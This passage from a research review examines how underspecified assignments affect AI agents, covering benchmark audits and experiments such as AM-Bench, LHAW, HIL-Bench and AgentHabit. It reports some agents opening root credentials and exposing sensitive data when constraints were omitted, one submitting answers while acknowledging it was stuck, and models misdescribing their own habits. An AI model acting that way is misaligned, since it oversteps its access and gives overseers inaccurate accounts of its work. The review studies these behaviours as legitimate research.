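Discretion lowered prices in Punjab and went with shorter job tenures in the hiring study. A simplified version of Kala's model can help explain why the results differ. A firm that spends $k$ earns revenue $A\sqrt{k}$, where $A$ describes the state of the market. The ministry also has other uses for the money, so its payoff is $A\sqrt{k} - 2k$. The manager cares less about those other uses and wants to maximise $A\sqrt{k} - \lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is less than 2. The manager therefore chooses

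$$k = \left(\frac{A}{2\lambda}\right)^2,$$

which is always more than the ministry would choose if it knew $A$.

Only the manager knows $A$ when it is time to spend. The ministry knows that $A$ has two equally likely values, which average 20. If it fixes the spending in advance, its best choice is 25. The table gives the ministry's average payoff when the market is very uncertain ($A$ is 10 or 30) and when it is fairly predictable ($A$ is 18 or 22).

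| How the spending is settled | Uncertain market | Predictable market |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry fixes it in advance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Manager decides, with similar aims ($\lambda = 5/3$) | 60.0 | 48.5 |
| Manager decides, with different aims ($\lambda = 5/4$) | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| Ministry decides after an honest answer from the manager | 62.5 | 50.5 |

Discretion beats a fixed instruction only when the manager knows much more than the ministry and wants nearly the same thing. In the predictable market, even the manager with similar aims does slightly worse than the instruction, because the manager's knowledge adds so little. Asking the manager works best in both markets, but in the uncertain one it adds only 2.5 to what the manager with similar aims would achieve alone.

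The procurement officers in Punjab were close to the shops they bought from, and the pollution board had some idea which plants were dirty, so both knew things that no general rule contained. Their aims also seem to have been close enough to the government's, or at least closer than those of the monitors who delayed approvals. Kala notes that Punjab's government had to deal with both officers and monitors who had interests of their own. In India's state-owned firms, the programme removed the ministry's own check on the managers, so the ministry lost more of what it wanted.

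Hoffman and colleagues model a hiring manager's mistakes the same way as a preference for the wrong applicants, since both lead the manager to value something that doesn't help the firm. The employer's loss is the same, but the remedy may differ. Feedback about how long past hires stayed could correct a mistaken manager, while a manager who prefers applicants with similar hobbies may need a limit on exceptions.

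### Applying the results to AI agents

Four of the five studies took place in public bodies or state-owned firms, where controls may be unusually tight. Private firms have more reason to drop approval steps that cost more than they save, and a firm that has already done so will gain less from loosening control further than Punjab did. All five studies also concern how much discretion people were allowed, so a 9 percent price cut doesn't show what share of purchases call for judgment.

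An AI agent would lack many of the private interests that did harm in these studies, but it can still be mistaken, as the hiring managers were, and its mistakes may be more alike than theirs. If 15 firms replaced the study's 445 hiring managers with the same model, they could all repeat the same hiring mistake. But a firm could check the agent's judgment much as Hoffman and colleagues checked the managers', by logging each time the agent departs from a recommendation and what happens afterwards.

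An AI purchasing agent may not have the knowledge that made discretion useful. An officer in Punjab can walk down the street and ask what paper costs. An agent that has only last year's price list is in much the same position as the ministry that fixes its spending in advance, even if its goals match the delegator's exactly.

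## Audits of what written assignments leave out

People who know the work can judge directly how much assignments leave unsaid by reading a sample of them. Most of the assignments audited come from software development, because many developers post their requests and results in public, but one audit covers a much wider range of jobs.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations to test OpenAI's models on realistic work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on something they had produced in their jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a finished piece of work to compare with the AI's version.

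Other experts from the same occupations then rated 89.3 percent of the requests as well-specified, 8.4 percent as underspecified and 2.3 percent as overspecified.

A task rated "well-specified" could still leave many choices open. The rating meant that the instructions closely matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail, and people at work expect to fill in a great deal themselves. An experienced analyst would probably rate the sales manager's request for a monthly report well-specified, despite its twelve open choices, because managers normally ask for reports that way. Low ratings identify requests that are unusually vague for their field.

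Each task had also been through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions along the way. One reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. A fair test needs a rule like this, but the rule removes many of the gaps an audit is meant to count. If, say, a third of the first drafts had been too vague and reviewers had fixed three-quarters of those, about 8 percent of the final tasks would be rated too vague.

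Unlike most delegators, the people writing the requests had also already done the work and knew which questions came up. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication with other people or on extensive tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely put into words. They acknowledge that working out a task's context often takes effort in real life, and GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the prompts.

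Even these polished requests probably left a fair amount open. The experts who graded the results considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. Agreement between two graders of the same work averaged 71 percent, and some of the disagreement presumably concerned choices the request hadn't settled.

### Developers' ratings of GitHub issues

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents released in 2023, uses real issues from 12 open-source projects rather than requests written for a benchmark. An issue is a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its change works.

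OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers judged whether 1,699 of these issues said enough. Three developers rated each one on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires |
| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but there is a sensible reading |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like |
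| 3 | The issue is almost impossible to understand without more information |

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings for each issue and flagged the issue as underspecified if that rating was 2 or 3. It flagged 38.3 percent of the issues.

Keeping the worst of three ratings raises the share of issues flagged. If each developer had the same independent chance $p$ of flagging an issue, the chance that at least one of three would flag it is $1-(1-p)^3$, which is 38.3 percent when $p$ is about 15 percent. In practice, developers are more likely to agree about the vaguest issues, so the rate for a single reader should be between 15 and 38 percent. OpenAI described its filtering as probably overzealous, but strict filtering was reasonable when the aim was a clean test.

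The cut-off between 1 and 2 matters more for measuring judgment. An issue rated 1 passed, although filling in its blanks sensibly is what unprompted judgment consists of. Many of the issues that OpenAI flagged may instead require the developer to ask, because judgment wouldn't be enough. The 38.3 percent is therefore closer to a measure of how often people need clarification. OpenAI published the individual ratings, so anyone can count the issues rated 1.

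### One issue, gap by gap

One of the issues concerns scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` and then ignores it. In a report of a few lines, the user links to the relevant code and ends by asking whether they have missed something. The report leaves at least seven things open.

| What the issue leaves open | How a developer could settle it |
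|---|---|
| Whether the function ignores `copy` by mistake or by design | Read the code and its history, or ask |
| Whether to make `copy` work or phase it out | Infer from what the library's users need, or ask |
| How many versions to wait before removing it | Look up earlier removals |
| What type of warning to show in the meantime | Follow the project's convention |
| Whether programs that already use `copy` should keep running until then | Follow the project's convention |
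| How to word the warning | Guess, since any clear wording will do |
| Whether other functions ignore a setting in the same way | Search the code |

Only the second choice clearly depends on what people want from the library, and it has two defensible answers. Making `copy` work would address the user's complaint. The developers who resolved the issue instead decided to phase the setting out, and they settled the wording of the warning while discussing the change.

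The hidden test requires that exact wording, so, as OpenAI points out, an agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of passing, however well it judges everything else. The wording was the least important choice on the list, but it decides the result. On the actual project, the issue was ordinary work because the people involved could talk to each other.

OpenAI presents this case as a fault in the test, but the fault could equally be that the issue didn't mention the warning. Later audits show how easily this kind of problem can be attributed to either the test or the issue.

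### What became of the benchmark

OpenAI kept 500 of the issues as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. GPT-4o solved 33 percent of them in August 2024, and by early 2026 the best score was about 81 percent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. All the leading models it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. That is 82 problems, or about a sixth of a collection that developers had already screened for such faults. (OpenAI picked the 138 because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the other 362.)

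OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, 18.8 percent of the problems had "wide" tests, which check for things the description doesn't mention. The SWE-Bench Pro audit calls the same category "underspecified prompts", so someone comparing the two audits by their labels could conclude that the problem was new.

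The difference between the two descriptions of the fault doesn't matter to an agent, but it matters in a study of delegation because many of the unmentioned requirements never mattered to a delegator. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A solution that used another name could do everything the user asked for and still fail.

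### What people ask coding agents to do

Developers write GitHub issues for other developers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) looks at what they write to AI agents, using real working sessions collected from people who had installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, including 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command.

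The users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a user gives up on an agent's work entirely, the log usually doesn't reach the collection, so the collection may be missing some of the worst misunderstandings.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) audited the opening requests from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They excluded conversation, pasted AI output and anything else that wasn't a request for software work, which left 718 requests. A language model then sorted the contents of each request into categories. For bugs, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the computer setup and anything else. For new features, they were the feature, the motivation for it and anything else.

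In 88 percent of the requests, users gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link or a date. Only 7 percent of the 1,229 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. Kim and colleagues applied the same categories to both groups, so the rubric doesn't explain the gap. However, the gap is somewhat exaggerated because OpenAI had already removed the vaguest issues from SWE-bench Verified.

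The 88 percent figure is based on how many kinds of information a request contains, and a request that is sparse in this sense can still be sufficient. A user who asks for a button that exports a table as a spreadsheet has named the result they want, and an agent may not need to know why they want it. Sparse requests also aren't always short. The SWE-chat requests averaged 1,427 characters, or well over 200 words, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 characters for four coding benchmarks.

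A long request can also leave out what matters. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared issues that the 2024 annotators had found underspecified with issues that a language model had made vague by shortening them. The naturally vague ones contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. People often paste in what is on their screen without saying what they want to happen. In the *RealSWE* audit, only about 5 percent of users stated the desired behaviour or the motivation.

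Later messages supply some of what a first request omits. Kim and colleagues looked only at opening messages, but most SWE-chat sessions involve several exchanges. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify users by their behaviour over a whole session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. These users evidently had firm standards, and some seem to have found them easier to state once they had something to criticise.

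Another type, the "vague requester", is not a good measure of underspecified work, despite its name. The labelling instructions told the model to use it for anyone who mostly gave short commands, confirmed things or picked from options. But a user who replies "the second one" to a clear question has settled something that was left open. The label also covers users who leave a decision to the agent because they don't mind which option it picks. The model's choice of type matched the human one for only 69 of 100 sessions, so Baumann and colleagues caution against taking such labels at face value.

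### Standing instructions and software requirements

A company that builds a product on a language model writes one set of instructions for thousands of conversations it won't see. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel adviser whose instructions ask for a friendly tone, forbid bookings and tell the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. The instructions don't mention visas or bad weather, so a customer planning a week in China in July may or may not hear about either.

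Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three products: the travel adviser, a tool that writes product descriptions and a tool that explains code. They took 21 of the 60 from published prompts. For the other 39, they had a language model brainstorm possible failures and examine faulty answers, and they kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

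The 65 percent figure depends on how long Yang and colleagues chose to make their lists, so it doesn't show that the published prompts omitted 65 percent of what mattered. With 40 requirements for each product instead of 20, and the same 21 from published prompts, the omitted share would have been over 80 percent.

The requirements that the prompts missed were more often conditional than the published ones, meaning that they applied only in some conversations, such as a visa reminder for trips abroad. Of the 39 additions, 21 were conditional, compared with only 3 of the 21 published requirements. This fits the earlier argument that a delegator has little reason to write a rule for each unlikely case, even though many of them will come up in a busy product.

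Models filled some of these gaps on their own. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98 percent of the time without being told to. The three models they tested did so in 41.1 percent of cases overall, but in only 22.9 percent for conditional requirements. The figure was 65.2 percent for requirements from the published prompts, so developers had often written down things the model would have done anyway.

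Writing everything down didn't solve the problem either. The models met 98.7 percent of requirements when each was given alone, but GPT-4o met only 85 percent when one prompt contained 19. Each extra instruction took time to write and made these models more likely to miss another. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can presumably handle longer lists.

Incomplete requirements were a familiar problem long before language models. The NaPiRE surveys (*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*) cover the problems software companies have with requirements, including incomplete or hidden requirements.

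A company's report of such a problem gives little indication of how many requirements a typical project was missing. Respondents also complain only about gaps that they noticed and that hurt them. If a developer quietly made the right choice, nobody would remember the omission when answering the survey. Surveys like this therefore record failures of judgment much better than they record how often judgment was needed.

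### Why the estimates differ

In one of these audits, 8 percent of assignments give too little information. The share is 38 percent in another and, on a loose reading, 88 percent in a third. Much of the difference comes from what each audit counts as missing, as the sales manager's one-line request for a monthly report illustrates.

| Audit | Standard | Likely verdict on the sales report |
|---|---|---|
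| Patwardhan and colleagues | As clear as requests in the occupation usually are | Well-specified |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Has a sensible reading of what success requires | Blanks to fill in, but acceptable |
| Kim and colleagues | Gives more than the bare task | Sparse |
| Yang and colleagues | States every requirement that someone considers important | Underspecified in several ways |

These verdicts are all correct, but the first two are about whether a competent person could proceed with the work, and the last two are about how much that person would have to fill in.

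Reviewers can disagree even when they share a standard. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's investigating agents and a researcher who checked their findings judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks judged 249 to be broken.

The result also depends on what the reader may consult. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code, because nearby code and conventions often resolve what looks ambiguous in the request. The effect would be at least as large in an office. Someone who has only the sales manager's sentence faces twelve open choices. Having access to the company's files reduces these to eight, and also knowing its conventions reduces them to five. Asking the manager who may see the draft leaves four, including the order of the regions, which doesn't matter.

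## Experiments that withhold information from AI agents

Reading an assignment can show what information is missing, but not whether an agent can do the work without it. To test this, researchers take a task that AI agents can usually do, remove part of the description or make it vague, and grade the work against the full description. Because they know exactly what information they withheld, they can check whether the agent found it elsewhere, asked for it, guessed or got stuck.

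For the sales report, a researcher might delete the rule on returns from an otherwise complete brief. One agent finds the rule in the sales policy, and another asks the manager. A third subtracts returns because most companies do, and a fourth reports gross sales without noticing there was a choice. If this company happens to report gross sales, the fourth agent passes and the third fails, although the third understood the problem better.

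These experiments measure how well agents cope with missing information, but they can't measure how often delegated work lacks information, because the researchers removed it themselves. For LHAW, Pu and colleagues removed information from a set of office tasks to make 233 variants. In trials, 146 proved outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, and the other 18 had become different tasks. The researchers then selected 40 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 15 benign variants to get closer to the mix they wanted. A different selection would have given the same agents different average scores.

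Anyone applying the results to real work therefore needs a separate estimate of how common gaps are. Suppose an agent succeeds on 76.5 percent of complete tasks and 12.5 percent of tasks with no stated goal, which are the averages in one of the experiments below. It would succeed on about 70 percent of tasks overall if a tenth had no stated goal, and on 44.5 percent if half did.

### Six kinds of gap

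AM-Bench (October 2026) compares more kinds of gaps in the information given to agents than the other experiments do. Goals, context and constraints can each be ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues adapted the benchmark's 48 tasks from two existing ones. The tasks include transcribing audio, repairing a software installation and setting the permissions on a shared folder.

The five models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and controls what it sees next. Each of the 20 combinations of model and harness attempted all seven versions of the 48 tasks three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

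| Version of the task | Finished the work | Respected the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
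| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0.

Some of the drop in performance when goals are unclear comes from agents behaving sensibly. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. The version with the missing goal names the file and lists several prohibitions but contains no request. A sensible worker would stop and ask, which AM-Bench records as unfinished work because nobody replies. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, but the grader still checks for the number of lines, so an agent that submitted an excellent paragraph about the contents would fail.

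Even so, fewer than a third of the runs with a missing goal included a question. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, where 112 of the 141 runs with a missing goal ended with the work unfinished and no constraint broken. The agent had asked for information in 55 of those runs and stopped or failed without asking in the other 57.

Success on complete tasks poorly predicted success on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest average success on the complete versions and the lowest on the other six versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on those six, succeeding 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

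### How far to trust the fall in compliance

The 73.0-point fall is the average of a 52.1-point fall when the constraints were ambiguous and a 94.0-point fall when they were missing. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded, whatever the model or harness. Such a uniform result is a reason to examine the test itself.

As in the meeting-scheduling task described earlier, the grader marked agents on restrictions they hadn't been told about. The instructions for building these versions also allowed, but didn't require, the request to invite agents to use protected material. When Huang and colleagues removed a restriction, they also made the tools that opened protected material look more harmless. The complete scheduling task describes one tool as opening "private readiness metadata" that the task does not need. With the constraints missing, the same tool opens "the readiness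 profile for this task". An agent could therefore be penalized for opening material that the request invited it to use and the tool description presented as relevant.

An agent that asked for permission couldn't have gained from it either, since no one answered. Huang and colleagues estimate what answers would have been worth. For each run, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, $J$ be 1 if it succeeded, and $F$ be the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

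$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)J + CF.$$

Any run in which the agent asks a question gets the score the agent would normally earn with full information. With this adjustment, success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals are missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints are missing. The method overestimates the benefit of replies, because it assumes a complete answer and ignores any restriction the agent broke before asking. Even so, the lack of replies explains very little of the fall in compliance, because agents hardly ever asked.

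The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. Agents complied in just under half of all runs with ambiguous constraints. In the scheduling task, this version keeps a ban on clearly secret material, and the agent has to judge whether a particular profile falls under the ban. But according to the tool's description in this version, the profile helps to confirm the limits of the final submission, so an agent could reasonably think it needed the profile and discover the secrets only after opening it.

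Agents respected almost every restriction they knew about, but showed little caution of their own when the instructions left it out. In 33 tasks, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness had access to the same types of restricted tool in every version of the task. It exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with complete instructions and in 98 of 99 runs with the constraints missing. When the constraints were missing from a task to set up cloud storage, it opened a packet of root credentials, which give control of an entire system, although it had finished the task without them when given complete instructions.

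Some people would have hesitated over root credentials, but how many is unknown because no people took the test. The 73.0-point difference reflects the combined effect of leaving out a rule and making it easy, and apparently helpful, to break. An experiment that dropped the rule but kept the honest tool descriptions would show how much of the difference comes from the omission alone.

### Gaps that agents can close by searching

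Agents respond to unclear context mainly by searching for more information. In AM-Bench, they used 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on task versions with unclear context than on complete versions, an increase of 62 percent. Much of this effort was unproductive. With ambiguous context, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted irrelevant sources in three-quarters of the runs that could be checked from the records, though about half of those runs still finished the work.

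LHAW at first seems to contradict this. On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91.7 percent of tasks with missing context without asking anything. It solved 40.8 percent of those with a missing input and 36.7 percent of those with a missing constraint. (An agent solves a task here if at least one of three attempts succeeds.)

The results probably differ mostly because the two teams define their categories differently. Pu and colleagues count files and data sources as inputs, so their context category is mainly background knowledge, such as jargon and business logic, which a language model often already has. The context gaps in AM-Bench include facts that exist in only one place. The LHAW scores also appear to rest on only about a dozen tasks with missing context. Still, both results fit the earlier expectation that agents would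 have less trouble with general conventions than with facts specific to one company.

Better agents also need less help with things they can look up. For Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. A second model, playing the user, had the full text and could also tell the agent which files needed changing, though the agent could work that out from the code. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, obtained file locations from the simulated user for about 30 percent of issues, while Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, did so for 12 percent.

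| Model | Issues solved without file locations | Issues solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55.4% | 52.4% |

The agents chose when to ask, so the two columns cover different issues, and differences in their difficulty may explain some of the gap. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse after getting the locations. It often searched the code for information it had already received.

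When Claude Sonnet 4 had no user to ask, it compensated for the missing details by exploring the code extensively and trying many solutions. Because of this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 shortened issues in that setting.

Outside software, GPT-5 (released in August 2025) did worse on GDPval requests that had been shortened to 42 percent of their original length. The result doesn't show which omissions hurt, because removing the authoritative source does far more damage than removing three polite sentences.

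### What asking recovers

In LHAW, every agent attempted the reduced tasks both with and without a simulated user to ask. This user was a language model that answered questions about the missing information and told the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. These are the results for 100 MCP-Atlas tasks in a paper from February 2026.

| Model | Complete task | Reduced, no one to ask | Reduced, could ask | Attempts with a question |
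|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro started at 46 percent, and the paper reports its gain as 26 points in one place and 31 in another.

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for three of these four models, but none of them got back to its original score. Pu and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding can cause further failures once the work is under way. Poor questions probably also limited the recovery. A language model that reviewed the questions often found several combined into one. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked about things it didn't need to know in 38 percent of the attempts that included a question.

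The scores without asking also overstate how well guessing would work in real delegation. An agent with a 30 percent chance of guessing the returns rule correctly will be right at least once in three independent attempts about 66 percent of the time. The sales manager receives only one report, which has a 30 percent chance of being right.

On SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks with information removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent whether or not it could ask questions, and it asked in 11 percent of attempts when it could. GPT-5.2 solved 69 percent without being able to ask and 91 percent when it could, and it asked in 81 percent of those attempts. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be the better choice for a manager who is hard to reach, and GPT-5.2 for one who has time to answer questions.

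A sentence in the instructions can move an agent between these styles. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. Over 300 attempts, it asked the busy user 124 questions and scored 16.7 points higher on partial progress than it did with no one to ask. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the busy user's 124. This suggests the agent had some sense of which questions mattered most.

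How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness, the software around it. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3 percent of runs on incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, but in only 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. A model's rate of asking therefore means little without the name of the harness, and records of deployed agents are a better guide to what happens in practice.

Asking helps only if the agent notices that information is missing and then uses the answer, and Ambig-SWE tests these abilities separately. Most of the models it tested almost never asked unless the prompt required them to, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory to measure how much the answers helped. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 percent of its score on the complete issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent.

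In another part of the study, the models had to tell shortened issues from complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84 percent, and the other four scored well below that. Claude Haiku 3.5 could therefore use answers well but was not very good at recognizing when it needed them. A delegator might do better to require such an agent to ask questions at the start of every assignment than to rely on it to recognize when it should.

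### Gaps that appear during the work

In most of these experiments, a careful reader of the request could spot at least some of the gaps. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (April 2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues tried to build gaps that emerge only once the work has begun. Half of their 300 tasks involve coding and half involve writing database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", for a total of 1,131.

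Missing information accounts for about 42 percent of the blockers. For example, a request to count quick pit stops in a motor-racing database doesn't include a cutoff for "quick." Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

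To check that agents had to start work before they could find the blockers, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. It asked about 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 63 percent when it could explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of the blockers.

| Model | Database tasks solved with all the answers | Database tasks solved when it had to ask | Coding tasks solved with all the answers | Coding tasks solved when it had to ask |
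|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

These falls are much larger than those in LHAW, and the experiment's design explains much of the difference. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, and an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent can therefore find most of the blockers and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62 percent of the blockers in the database tasks. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 62 percent chance of finding each, it finds all four in only about 15 percent of attempts. With three attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is 38 percent, which happens to be Claude's actual score.

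The simulated colleague was also less helpful than a real one. It replied "irrelevant question" to any question that didn't match a blocker, whereas a person might have guessed what the agent meant.

The main score combines the share of blockers the agent asks about, $R$ (recall), with the share of its questions that concern a blocker, $P$ (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This penalizes asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80 percent recall but 8 percent precision, and scores 14.5 percent. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 18.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.0 percent.

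The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that information was missing, so being able to ask made little difference. Claude was better at noticing missing information than at acting on it. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask about blockers. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on coding tasks, and the reverse, so it had learned more than where databases tend to be unclear. Every task contained blockers,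 so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would avoid unnecessary questions when an assignment already included all the information it needed.

### Gaps that pass unnoticed

Agents are most likely to ask when a gap stops them from working. In AM-Bench, they asked in 31.8 percent of runs with a missing goal, 15.6 percent with missing context and 4.9 percent with missing constraints. An agent without a goal doesn't know what to produce, while one that is missing a constraint can finish without having a reason to stop.

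Vague wording can hide a gap in a similar way. In AM-Bench, agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues likewise found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the reference altogether could make the gap easier to see. (Missing information still did more harm than ambiguity in AM-Bench, where nobody answered questions.)

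A wrong assumption is especially serious when the agent can change things. UnderSpecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Ji and colleagues, covers instructions for deploying and running software systems. According to Huang and colleagues, it varies the clarity of the request, the certainty of the target and the scope of the action, then checks whether the agent acted on the wrong target or went further than the request allowed. For example, an agent asked to clear out the old test server might delete the wrong server, or delete the right one along with its backups. A score for task completion would not reflect the second mistake.

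Most everyday requests have no single right answer that a grader could check. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore recorded what agents do by default instead of marking them right or wrong. Each of 18 models attempted 86 everyday tasks three times, with a simulated user who could answer questions. When information was missing, an agent could ask and wait, answer and ask at the same time, state its assumptions, make them silently, or leave out the part it couldn't do.

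Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often made them without saying so. A traveller who relies on public transport might book a hotel based on a travel plan before finding out that the plan assumes a car. If the agent had stated this assumption, the traveller could have corrected it in one sentence. A stated assumption takes less of the delegator's time than a question and doesn't interrupt the work, but it is useful only if someone reads it before acting on the result.

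Agents do not reliably describe how they handle missing information. Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models what they usually do. In 62.1 percent of answers, the models chose proceeding with stated assumptions, but they did this in only 35.5 percent of the relevant runs. They reported in 91.4 percent of answers that they ask the user questions both before and after giving a first substantial result, but did so in only 15.9 percent of runs. A delegator can learn more about how an agent handles missing information by giving it a few incomplete assignments and watching what it does than by asking it.

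The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments are the GPT-5.6 models, tested in AM-Bench and AgentHabit, and Claude Opus 5, tested in AgentHabit. Both companies have since released stronger models, and some of the scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models don't necessarily have better habits, though, and prompts don't always change those habits. Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way each did least often. The larger model went from doing so 1.6 percent of the time to 11.6 percent, and the smaller one stayed at 1.6 percent.

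## What records of deployed agents show

Records of agents in use come from assignments that people wanted done, with whatever gaps those people happened to leave rather than gaps chosen by researchers for an experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses such records to tally who made each decision. It covers about 400,000 sessions between roughly 235,000 people and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or needs the user again. In 56 percent of the sessions, the work was writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. The rest included running software, planning, analysing data and writing documents.

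### Planning and execution

Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session. The model sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then credited each one to the user or to Claude. Each session therefore has two scores, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

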